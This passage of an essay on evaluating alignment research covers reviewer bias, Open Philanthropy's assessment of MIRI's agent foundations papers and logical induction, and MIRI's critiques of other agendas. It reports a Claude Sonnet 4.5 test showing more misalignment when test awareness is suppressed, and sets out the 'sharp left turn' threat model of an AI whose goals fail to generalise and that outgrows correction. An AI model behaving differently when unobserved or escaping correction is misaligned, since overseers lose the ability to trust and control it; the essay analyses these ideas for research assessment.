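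This resembles Mahoney's result, and his study is sometimes grouped with tests of the same bias. But both of his clear-cut versions reported an effect, in opposite directions, so a preference for positive results does not explain why reviewers treated them differently. Emerson and colleagues did not vary whether the finding agreed with reviewers' beliefs. Their larger sample makes it more credible that results can influence how carefully reviewers check the methods, but it adds little evidence that disagreement is the cause.

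*Nudging accurate scientific communication* (2023) measured bias towards positive results together with bias towards results that match one's beliefs. Participants compared experiments, and the researchers recorded how strongly each person believed the hypothesis, from −2 (strongest disbelief) to 2 (strongest belief). For someone with no opinion, a positive result raised the preference score by 0.37, and each one-point increase in belief added 0.29 to that effect. The estimates imply an increase of 0.95 for the strongest believers and a decrease of 0.21 for the strongest disbelievers, who did not seem to share the general preference for positive results.

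Preference for positive results looks weaker in some more realistic studies. Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, ran a field experiment with dummy submissions. Discover reports that they found a preference for statistically significant results, but not a large one, and that the few earlier studies with similar designs had generally found a stronger preference. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* examined the outcomes of real submissions. After adjustment for study quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with either no preference or a substantial one.

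### Measuring how far a rating follows belief

Keith Stanovich and Richard West (1997) designed the argument evaluation test to find out which assessors can set their beliefs aside. An average difference between groups does not show this. People first say how much they agree with several opinions. For each opinion, they then read an argument, a critic's reply and a rebuttal, and rate how strong the rebuttal is. In one item, Dale wants to reduce the national debt by cutting the salaries of members of Congress. A critic replies that the salaries are too small a part of the debt to matter, and Dale answers that the salaries are much higher than the average salary. His rebuttal is weak even if cutting the salaries is a good idea.

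The instructions tell people to assume that the factual statements are correct, so this is a small exercise in conditional assessment. Stanovich and West obtained separate quality ratings of the rebuttals from experts. For each person they then estimated, by regression, an equation of this form:

rating = a + b × (argument quality) + c × (agreement with the opinion)

The weight b measures how closely the person's ratings follow the experts' view of quality when agreement is held constant, and c measures how closely they follow the person's own opinion when quality is held constant. If all three variables are standardized and someone has a b of 0.4 and a c of 0.2, her rating rises by 0.4 standard deviations when quality rises by one standard deviation, and by 0.2 when her agreement rises by the same amount. An ideal assessor would have a high b and a c of zero.

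Stanovich and West found that people with greater cognitive ability, and people more willing to consider evidence against their own views, relied more on argument quality. But in later research on university students, they found very little relation between cognitive ability and the tendency to favour one's own side, so a funder may need to do more than find clever reviewers.

A funder could in principle give alignment assessors a similar test, with arguments from several camps, but it would need quality ratings that don't depend on the rater's camp. The experts in the original test only had to judge short exchanges about public policy. Experts on alignment belong to camps, and if theorists supplied all the quality ratings, an experimenter who disagreed with them might get a low b without being biased. The test would work best with criteria that every camp accepts, such as whether a reply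 addresses the objection.

### When suspicion is rational

Reviewers who rate a study lower because they disagree with its results are sometimes reasoning well. *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) suggests treating confirmation bias as a normal form of reasoning and asking when it fails. People with good evidence for a belief should be slow to give it up, and a flaw in the study is one possible explanation for a result that contradicts it.

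Suppose that 20% of studies have a serious flaw that readers can't see. For a particular reader, a certain result would be surprising. She thinks it has a probability of 0.5 in a flawed study but only 0.05 in a sound one. In 100 such studies, she would expect the result to appear in 10 of the 20 flawed ones and 4 of the 80 sound ones. When she sees it, the probability of a flaw is

P(flaw | result) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71

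A second reader gives the result a probability of 0.5 whether or not the study is flawed. He would expect it in 10 flawed studies and 40 sound ones, so his probability of a flaw stays at 10/50, or 20%. Both readers reason correctly from the same report, but only the first strongly suspects a flaw.

The calculation works only if a flawed study is more likely than a sound one to produce the surprising result. If the first reader thought the result equally unlikely in both, it would not change her estimate of whether the study was flawed. She should therefore be able to say roughly what kind of flaw could have produced the result.

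A reviewer who distrusts a study because she disagrees with its results may also have to distrust studies she likes. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported ten findings, nine of which were evidence that people can sense future events. *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* points out that his methods looked much like those of other psychologists. Readers who didn't believe him had to assume that his methods had an unknown flaw, which studies with more believable results might share.

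The defence does not cover a flaw that a reader can see. Eight children cannot be divided into three equal groups, whatever they did after the prizes stopped. Once both readers have noticed the mistake, its probability is 1 for both of them, whatever they believe about rewards. The second reader had less reason to look for mistakes, and a busy person may sensibly spend more time on results that seem wrong. But he still thought there was a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and a referee has agreed to check. Failing to check also doesn't justify giving the method a high score.

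Scientists seem to make this mistake with their own work too. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites an analysis of scientific papers in which 96% of the statistical errors favoured the scientists' own hypotheses. This may be because researchers recheck a calculation only when the answer disappoints them.

MacCoun accepts that people with different prior beliefs can reach different conclusions from the same evidence if they judge its strength soundly, but he doubts that they usually do. In one of the experiments he describes, students took a test for an invented enzyme deficiency. Those who tested positive scrutinised the test more and were more than twice as likely to repeat it. That seems reasonable, but they also rated the condition as less serious and more common than the other students did, which looks more like self-protection than careful reasoning.

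MacCoun also separates judging evidence from deciding what to do about it. A person who must accept or reject a claim needs a threshold, and the simplest formula for it is

p* = u(FP) / (u(FN) + u(FP))

where u(FP) is how bad it would be to accept a false claim and u(FN) is how bad it would be to reject a true one. Suppose one funder thinks that backing a worthless project is three times as bad as turning away a good one. Her threshold is 3/4. Another funder thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so his is 1/2. If both give a project a 60% chance of being good, only he should fund it. Their different attitudes to error justify different decisions, but they don't justify different ratings of the same evidence.

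The defence also makes it easy to count the same doubt twice. A referee may lower her quality score because the conclusion seems unlikely, and a funder may then discount the study for the same reason. The referee can avoid this by reporting her view of the method as described separately from how likely she thinks a hidden flaw is.

### Alignment research without decisive results

The participants were behaviourists, parapsychologists, orthopaedic reviewers, students and others with no particular connection to AI. The findings apply most directly to alignment research that produces a surprising measurement, such as the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% after researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Someone who expects current models to be well aligned might suspect that the intervention damaged the model and produced the bad behaviour.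 Someone who expects hidden misalignment would find 8% unsurprising and might not think of this. The suspicion is reasonable, and both people should want to know whether an equally large but unrelated change to the model's internal activity would also have raised the score.

Much alignment research has no result of this kind. The applicant in the opening example offers theorems about ideal reasoners. The grantmaker doubts that they matter for AI, but she has no particular reason to expect them to be false, so they don't surprise her the way evidence of telepathy surprises a sceptic. The rational defence of the agreement effect therefore doesn't justify suspecting errors in the proofs. She needs some other reason to trust them less than a colleague's proofs, such as a belief that people with implausible premises tend to be careless, and philosophers disagree about whether she may use that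 belief.

When results aren't decisive, a reviewer's beliefs may also have more influence. MacCoun describes an old hypothesis that jurors follow their personal sentiments most when the evidence is ambiguous, and cites several lines of research that support it. Mahoney's ambiguous manuscripts are a partial exception. Referees disliked these manuscripts whether the discussion supported or opposed behaviourism, so ambiguity made the referees harsher in general but not noticeably more partisan. Reviewers of an alignment project with unclear results could react in either way, by relying more on their own beliefs or by being harsher in general.

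Camps can also disagree about what the same evidence means. Jern and colleagues (2014) give the example of two doctors who favour different diagnoses, see the same high cholesterol reading and each become more confident in their own diagnosis. This can be rational if their background beliefs lead them to interpret the reading differently. Similarly, Leike sees good behaviour by current models as considerable evidence of progress, while Hubinger gives it less weight because he thinks a model with bad long-term goals would have a reason to behave well during training.

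Assessors also can't assume that judgments of method are neutral. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) cites several studies in which reviewers agreed no more about methodology than about a paper's significance. It also notes that geologists knew the evidence for continental drift well, but how far they trusted it depended on which part of the world they studied. Mahoney's referees expected their methodology ratings to agree closely (a coefficient of .69), but the actual coefficient was .03. An alignment theorist and an experimenter may disagree just as much about which methods are sound, and some of that disagreement could come from experience with different kinds of work.

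MacCoun reports that Lord and colleagues eliminated the agreement effect in a 1985 experiment by asking people to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had produced the opposite result. Telling people to be unbiased did not work. To counter the bias when judging the Claude test, an assessor could ask herself whether she would have objected to the same intervention if it had left the score at 0%.

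A theorem has no such obvious opposite, but the grantmaker can ask whether she would forgive the same gap in a proof by someone from her own camp. Koehler's findings also suggest asking specific questions, such as whether a lemma is correct or a control is adequate, before asking how good the work is overall. Specific questions help less with problem choice, because whether a theorist has picked a good question is a general judgment, and Koehler found a larger effect on general judgments than on specific ones.

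## Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI's research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, whose research it found unusually hard to evaluate. It asked how relevant MIRI's agent foundations agenda was to reducing the risks of advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. Open Philanthropy published many of the reviews of this research, so readers can check how far the reviewers judged relevance and progress separately.

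### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. The selection favoured newer staff, at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

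Seven computer science professors and one graduate student took part as outsiders. Open Philanthropy also called on four of its own advisors: Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. Two advisors reviewed each of the four written papers. The fifth result was confidential and not yet written up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. At the end, the staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

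Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had explained the plan to MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, in an email that Soares (2016) reprints in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The outsiders would judge the arguments, their novelty and difficulty, and what they added to the theory of reasoning, but not their effect on AI risk. The advisors would rate progress on MIRI's agenda while "holding aside what they think of the merit" of that agenda. They would then say separately how much it would help with AI risk to have more results of this kind.

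Open Philanthropy's form asked its advisors whether the obstacle MIRI had in mind was real, and then how far the paper addressed it "assuming the obstacle is real", so the rating of progress was meant to be conditional.

### A program that checks its successors

One of the papers, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned software that updates itself. Suppose a program may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version, it requires a proof that the new version will obey this rule. But the new version will install further versions based on its own proofs, so the old version must also establish that those proofs are reliable. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent, sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply prove that a successor using the same logic will prove only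 true statements.

One workaround is to give each version slightly stronger assumptions than its successor. A version of strength 3 can approve one of strength 2, which can approve one of strength 1. Each extra level assumes the existence of one more enormous set, called an inaccessible cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model of HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs, inside HOL itself. Their software automatically proves theorems of this form: if a statement can be proved inside the model by assuming n of these sets, then it is true outside the model, provided that n + 1 of them exist.

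The outside reviewer's report appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). As far as this reviewer knew, nobody had previously built a tower of any desired height in a general-purpose logic of this kind. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, though one of them could probably finish it in well under a year. The reviewer also found gaps in the paper, since Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a self-updating program and did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL. These judgments do not require any view about how developers will build advanced AI.

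### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy reported that both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. The HOL paper was a notable exception, and an unfinished paper by Vadim Kosoy got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

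The advisors generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude rather than calculating a figure from the two ratings.

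Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing about alignment in depth since 2001, when very few others were, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also accepted that its verdict might be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

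### Progress and relevance in the published reviews

The advisors separated the two questions most clearly when they reviewed the HOL paper. One doubted that practical AI systems would have serious trouble trusting themselves, since they could use the same kinds of evidence people use to judge their own reliability. But this advisor thought the paper was a meaningful step forward if the obstacle was real. Compared with some other safety research, the advisor found the paper's assumptions moderately less plausible but its case for relevance, given those assumptions, significantly stronger. The other advisor called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but still rated it less promising than usual for safety, mainly because "I don't think we live in a world where this is an issue".

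Another paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. It gives a method that eventually does as well as the best predictor in a given collection, provided that one of them is already as good as any predictor could be. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in the paper's proof. These judgments concern execution, and someone who fully accepted MIRI's worldview could have made them. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, published clarifications.

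The advisor who reviewed this paper was fairly sympathetic to the agenda. They found logical uncertainty very interesting and thought somebody should explore MIRI's general approach. But they thought the paper hardly addressed the problem, because it in effect assumes that a predictor that does well on short computations will also do well on long ones. The low rating for progress therefore didn't come from a low opinion of the topic. If anything, the weak progress lowered the rating for the paper's promise for safety, since the advisor gave the thin technical contribution as the reason for that rating.

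The reviews of "Inductive Coherence" are more mixed. The paper is about statements such as "the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit of π is 7". Nobody can check that digit, so a sensible reasoner would give the statement a probability of about 1/10 and make the probabilities for all ten possible digits add up to 1. The paper sets a standard for how such estimates should behave as a reasoner gets more time to think, and gives an algorithm that meets it.

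One outside reviewer said the theorems appeared correct but found them uninteresting, partly because the algorithm's running time is double-exponential. If it needed 2^(2ⁿ) steps, for example, n = 5 would take about 4 billion steps and n = 6 about 18 billion billion. This is a serious objection to an algorithm that someone means to run. Soares replied that MIRI was looking for an ideal of good reasoning, and that the existing ideals could not be computed at all, so "doubly exponential" was an improvement. The objection therefore depends on rejecting the premise that such theory is useful long before anyone can apply it. The reviewer also asked why the paper's properties were the right ones to focus on, which is a fair question even for someone who accepts that premise.

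An advisor raised another objection that grants the premise. The paper's guarantees concern what a reasoner does eventually, so a system could meet the standard and still be certain of something unproved when it has to act. But the advisor then cited a recent fix for over-optimism in a popular reinforcement learning algorithm as an example of what good research in this area looks like by default. That compared MIRI's work with good prosaic research, whereas a conditional assessment would have compared it with what a good theorist could have achieved.

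### Whether the work was weak or the reviewers missed its value

Before the reviews began, Soares told Beckstead how he expected them to turn out. The table gives some of his probabilities, which he said he hadn't thought about very hard.

| | Bad | Meh | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence": outside reviewers | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| "Inductive Coherence": advisors on progress | 15% | 40% | 45% |
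| "Inductive Coherence": advisors on importance for AI risk | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| HOL paper: outside reviewers | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| HOL paper: advisors on progress | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| HOL paper: advisors on importance for AI risk | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| "Asymptotic Convergence": outside reviewers | 35% | 57% | 8% |

Soares expected the advisors to rate progress more highly than importance, so he evidently thought they could separate the two to some extent. MIRI (2016) judged that the reviews mostly matched his predictions. There were two clear misses. He gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it got a very good one. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found some in "Asymptotic Convergence".

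Open Philanthropy acknowledged MIRI's prediction that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to talk to its staff. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence against substantial progress. Suppose the probability of substantial progress starts at 0.5, and reviewers would be unimpressed with probability 0.8 if MIRI had made such progress and 0.9 if it hadn't. After unimpressed reviews, the probability of substantial progress falls only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or about 0.47. If substantial progress would have left reviewers unimpressed with a probability of only 0.3, it falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all lack the same background.

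MIRI said the value lay in posing the right problem. Soares agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was very compelling alone. "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations between statements, "Asymptotic Convergence" learns from patterns, and MIRI had discovered that the obvious ways of doing each were incompatible. Soares had counted the two papers as a single result. Yudkowsky had also warned that the most useful ideas in AI safety would look simple, so a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think "Oh I could have thought of that". This may be true, but reviewers also react that way to ideas that are trivial.

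Outsiders disagreed about the verdict too. One donor, who knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics, thought the comparison with an unsupervised student was quite unfair. The donor thought that MIRI's main achievement was framing the problems, and that this takes longer in a new field than filling in details does in an established one. One of the advisors replied that the reviewers had also cared about framing, and pointed to the outsider who asked why MIRI had chosen those particular properties. The donor largely accepted this, but still gave MIRI more benefit of the doubt. Another commentator thought weak research explained the verdict much better than misunderstanding did, and could hardly imagine a fairer hearing than MIRI had received.

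To help decide between these explanations, Open Philanthropy could have asked the advisors to write out MIRI's reasoning until MIRI accepted their version, and only then to rate the papers. Soares said he would be very surprised if an advisor who understood both "Inductive Coherence" and precisely why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty still thought the paper had no bearing on the problem. No published review quite fits that description. The advisor who reviewed that paper thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result, and the one who reviewed "Asymptotic Convergence" was not entirely sure which obstacles MIRI had in mind.

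Dewey's 100 hours came closest to such a test, and he remained unconvinced. But Soares later admitted that he answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process, and that a summary Dewey wrote midway revealed many misunderstandings. Christiano's relative optimism fits MIRI's explanation better, since he knew the subject best. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, so he may have shared its premises as well as its knowledge.

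Dewey thought reviewers who had missed the point would have written less accurate summaries and dismissed everything, whereas these reviewers described the papers well and praised the HOL paper. This is decent evidence that they weren't simply hostile to MIRI, but weaker evidence that they could recognise progress on logical uncertainty, because the HOL paper belonged to an established field with its own experts.

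A mathematician could settle some of the disputes. A reviewer asked why "Asymptotic Convergence" had ignored a standard method that gives more weight to predictors with good records. Soares replied that the paper contains an example built to defeat that method, in which a long run of results all depend on one coin toss. After a run of heads, the method assigns heads a probability close to 1, although the whole run reflects only one toss. If he was right, the reviewer had missed something in the paper. But a few such checks could show only whether the reviewers had read carefully, and the larger disagreement was about whether the papers would lead to anything useful.

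### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

MIRI argued that the two criticised papers had already led directly to a more significant result called logical induction. This result was the confidential fifth item in the review, so no outside reviewer had seen it.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction using a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets each share's daily price, which is the probability it assigns to the statement that day. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

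This single condition forces the reasoner to set prices that fit both logic and statistical patterns. Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at $0.50 and its negation at $0.60. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.10 and will owe exactly $1, because exactly one of the two is true. Or suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is 7" at $0.30 for one distant digit after another. A trader who sells these shares will owe $1 on about one in ten of them, earning about $0.20 a share on average. To stop such traders from profiting forever, the reasoner has to correct both kinds of mistake. "Inductive Coherence" had dealt with the logical kind and "Asymptotic Convergence" with the statistical kind.

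A computer can, in principle, produce such prices. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes the method roughly as follows. For any trader, there are prices at which that trader makes no trades. The algorithm goes through a list of all the traders, adds more of them each day to a single "supertrader", and sets that day's prices so that the supertrader cannot exploit those prices.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) still calls the result the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. But the guarantee again concerns the long run, and prices can be badly wrong for any finite time, so the advisor's objection to "Inductive Coherence" applies to logical induction too.

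In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. Open Philanthropy said one of the main reasons was that a machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and the machine learning community generally regarded them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

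Most of its advisors' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, but it had become more confident that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". By the expected-value formula, such a chance can justify funding an agenda that will probably fail. The review raised Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's researchers. It also made the agenda look somewhat better, because the reviewer cared about AI safety and presumably wasn't impressed by the mathematics alone.

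This was still only one review, and Open Philanthropy did not have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the reviewer was enthusiastic about the theorem, its relevance or both. A funder who keeps asking outstanding researchers may also eventually find one who is enthusiastic about even a weak agenda. The commentator who had favoured the weak-research explanation had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. After the grant, the commentator conceded, and the winner sent the money to MIRI.

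### Dewey's reasons for doubt

Also in 2017, Dewey published his own view of MIRI's research, which he called "highly reliable agent design". He used the term for work that tries to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, that some plausible mistakes in an AI system's design would be catastrophic, and that developers should worry if they could not describe what their system was doing.

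He gave only about a 25% chance that such a theory would apply to early advanced AI. He knew of no case in which a complete description of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. AIXI, a well-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, had inspired some researchers but had not been usable in this way. Even a correct theory might take too much computation to approximate, or might use concepts that don't fit the systems people build.

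Dewey also counted other researchers' lack of interest against the agenda, because he would have expected more of them to support it if it were good basic science, even if it wasn't to their taste. With this in mind, he put the chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help build aligned AI at about 20%, assuming people did relatively little other alignment research.

He then halved that estimate to about 10% because he saw a more promising alternative in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He gave about a 75% chance that something along these lines would look better than MIRI's approach. He was comparing agendas in this last step, so the reduction has no bearing on how well MIRI's researchers did their work.

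Dewey considered a case where he thought his argument from lack of interest failed. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on poor communication and social barriers. He knew of a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory and thought well of it. He treated highly reliable agent design differently because he had no such testimony for it. A strong review of logical induction by a respected machine learning researcher is close to the evidence he lacked.

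Soares replied that MIRI was not trying to prevent one specific failure. Any system that reasons about the physical world will be uncertain about the consequences of what it knows, and he expected a good theory of that uncertainty to be useful in the way probability theory is in machine learning. Dewey thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's view a chance as low as 1%, because its researchers were thoughtful and had seen the risks of AI early. He also thought AI researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect this kind of work than other alignment research. He supported continuing MIRI's work at about its existing size and was ambivalent about expanding it.

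### MIRI's research after 2017

MIRI was already changing its research focus when it received the larger grant. Between 2017 and 2020, it shifted from mainly agent foundations work to alignment research that involved much more engineering, and it stopped publishing much of its work. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris describes his technical work there as mostly "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Outsiders could hardly repeat the 2016 assessment without access to the results.

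MIRI does not seem to have scaled back its alignment research for lack of money. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, compared with about $2 million in 2016, and received major support in 2020 and 2021 from donors that MIRI (2024) does not name. It began to scale back the research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to communications and governance in 2023. It had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, was going far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI's new strategy still includes research, but MIRI (2024) expects policy and communications to take priority.

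In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee calls the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and says that many of its ideas became foundational to discussions of agency in AI. They also say that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. An employee is not a neutral judge, but admitting the later failure makes the praise a little more credible.

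Halfway through the advisors' 20-year period, which ends in 2036, the most capable AI systems are deep neural networks. The scenario in which the advisors thought MIRI's work least useful therefore looks much more likely than in 2016. A MIRI employee argues in the same discussion that it was "never a crux" for Yudkowsky whether AI came from deep learning or from symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. The employee thinks deep learning makes alignment harder because developers grow these systems without understanding them. A critic in that discussion finds it odd that Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years, then changed his mind about them but kept nearly the same conclusions.

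In 2016, Soares already thought that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, which supports the employee on one point. But he suspected that he was more hopeful than the advisors that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He wanted a change as large as the one from expert systems to deep learning, towards AI whose reasoning people understand in principle. No such change has happened, so the advisors' doubts about relevance have held up well on this point. Soares also thought that aligning AI without that understanding would be very hard. MIRI still believes this and now wants governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI until people understand much more.

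## MIRI and Paul Christiano on difficulty and continuity

Eliezer Yudkowsky assessed the rest of the field in an online question session with invited researchers in September 2021, after outsiders had reviewed MIRI's own research in 2016. He thought almost everybody in AI safety was avoiding the hard problems because people like projects they know will succeed and lead to a paper. With a few exceptions, he considered the field's output "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

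Yudkowsky called a paper "predictable" if it taught him nothing he couldn't have said before it was written. Others could apparently check that by asking him for predictions. In the debate that followed, a machine learning researcher suggested a test case, which was whether larger models cope better or worse with data unlike their training data. Experts would have disagreed about the answer, and this researcher had guessed wrong. Yudkowsky replied that neither answer had any clear bearing on alignment. The result was new to the field, so his real objection was that it was irrelevant, a judgment that depends on his premises about superintelligence.

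Yudkowsky spoke differently of a few people. Paul Christiano, one of the advisors in the 2016 review, had by then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Yudkowsky thought Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but he also thought something might go right if there were ten more people like Christiano. He expected Olah's interpretability work to achieve too little, too late, but thought it was on a path to something important. He also praised Stuart Armstrong's work on why it is hard to build an AI that lets people switch it off. So Yudkowsky could admire a researcher's choice of problem while rejecting their ideas, though he did this only for people working on what he considered important.

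Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected that Yudkowsky had the burden of proof backwards. Posts about prosaic alignment usually explain how the work could succeed, Shimi argued, so if MIRI claimed that all such work would fail, it should explain why. He also suspected that Yudkowsky was generalising from a handful of posts and papers.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that Yudkowsky considered MIRI's own work inadequate too, and that Shimi's list of promising researchers included several whom Yudkowsky had praised or MIRI supported. Shimi replied that he had taken the verdict to mean that the work was worthless and the researchers only pretended to care. He now took it to mean that the work might be interesting but didn't bring a solution much closer. Shimi and Yudkowsky may have roughly agreed about which researchers were best but disagreed enormously about how much the best work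 was worth.

Shimi still had a point about the burden of proof. A researcher who wants funding should explain how the work could help, but a critic makes a much stronger claim by saying that almost nothing in a field can help. Yudkowsky only briefly sketched his argument for that claim in the question session.

### The sharp left turn

In July 2022, Soares applied a version of that argument to other people's research. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's capabilities suddenly begin to generalise to situations unlike those in training, but its alignment does not.

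The argument goes roughly like this. Developers train a system on tasks where they can check its behaviour, and it behaves well. At some point it becomes able to reason about almost anything, perhaps quickly and partly through its own thinking instead of further training. Its abilities carry over to new areas because good reasoning works everywhere. Nothing similar ensures that its goals carry over, since training shaped them only through behaviour in the old situations. If the goals only looked right in those situations, the system will now pursue something else, and it may be too capable for anyone to correct.

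Human evolution is the main analogy. Natural selection gave people desires that led them to have children, and people later invented birth control. Human abilities carried over to the modern world, but the link between those desires and having children largely did not. Soares adds that much of what people can now do comes from culture and textbooks, not genes. He expects an AI system to gain abilities in a similar way, without the training process correcting its goals at each step.

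Yudkowsky gives the example of a young AI that developers have trained to believe 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts. If they make it much more capable without retraining it, its general grasp of arithmetic will probably override the patch. He thinks training a weak system not to manipulate people is a similar patch, and that developers could not fix the failure afterwards by marking the bad behaviour as wrong, because the AI would already have killed them.

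Someone can reject this argument by denying that abilities will jump, as Christiano does, or by denying that goals will fail to carry over, as the researcher Quintin Pope does.

### Soares on other people's agendas

Soares reviewed about a dozen approaches, mostly in short dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers. By his count, at least nine assume the hard problem away or try to avoid it. Two might add a little safety if somebody else solves it. About three approaches that MIRI supports work on part of it, and one or two others might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations.

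One of the nine is a plan that Hubinger had described to Soares in conversation. As Soares understood it, researchers should find a way to train AI that is both capable and aligned, then publish the method, since nobody will want to make their own AI misaligned. Soares answers in eight sentences. In the table, a sentence counts as a claim about premises if it would not persuade someone who expects no sharp left turn, and as a claim about problem choice if someone who shares Hubinger's assumptions could still accept it.

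| Soares's answer to Hubinger, sentence by sentence | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| The plan has not made the problem easier. | Problem choice |
| It amounts to finding, and then spreading, a training method that must keep a system aligned through the sharp left turn. | Premise |
| This adds two more steps to a solution that the plan takes for granted. | Problem choice |
| The plan makes no progress on the hard problems. | Premise |
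| Capabilities and alignment go together in today's systems, but that is little reason to think they will after the turn. | Premise |
| Soares expects that they won't. | Premise |
| Relying on this feature of today's systems comes close to assuming the problem away. | Premise |
| Soares may not understand the proposal, and has had trouble finding plans in Hubinger's writing. | Execution |

Five of the eight sentences concern premises. The only remark about execution is on how clearly Hubinger writes, and Soares offers it partly to excuse his own possible misunderstanding.

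Soares's assessment of interpretability, addressed to an imaginary Neel Nanda, is kinder. Seven of its eleven sentences are about problem choice. In four of them he says that interpretability tools are useful and deserve more effort. In two he complains that researchers are aiming for far less than understanding an advanced AI well enough to reshape it. In another he promises to count a more ambitious attempt as work on the central problem. In three sentences about premises, he lists what would have to be true for interpretability to solve the problem, doubts all of it, and expects the tools to play only a supporting role. In the remaining sentence he says he wants more attempts on the hard problem, even if he has little hope for any one of them.

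None of these nineteen sentences would help a grantmaker decide whether Hubinger or Nanda runs good experiments. Soares wasn't trying to answer that question, but a reader could easily form a low opinion of nine research groups without learning anything about how well they do their research.

Soares acknowledges limits to his review, saying that he is probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways. He showed a few of the dialogues to the people concerned, but didn't show most of them, to save time. He admits he put too little effort into passing their "ideological Turing Tests", meaning that he might not be able to state their views well enough to be taken for a supporter. He also worked on the problem himself for a few years and failed. He notes that MIRI funds, or has offered to fund, almost everyone whose research he puts in the best group, so his favourable opinion of them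 is no coincidence.

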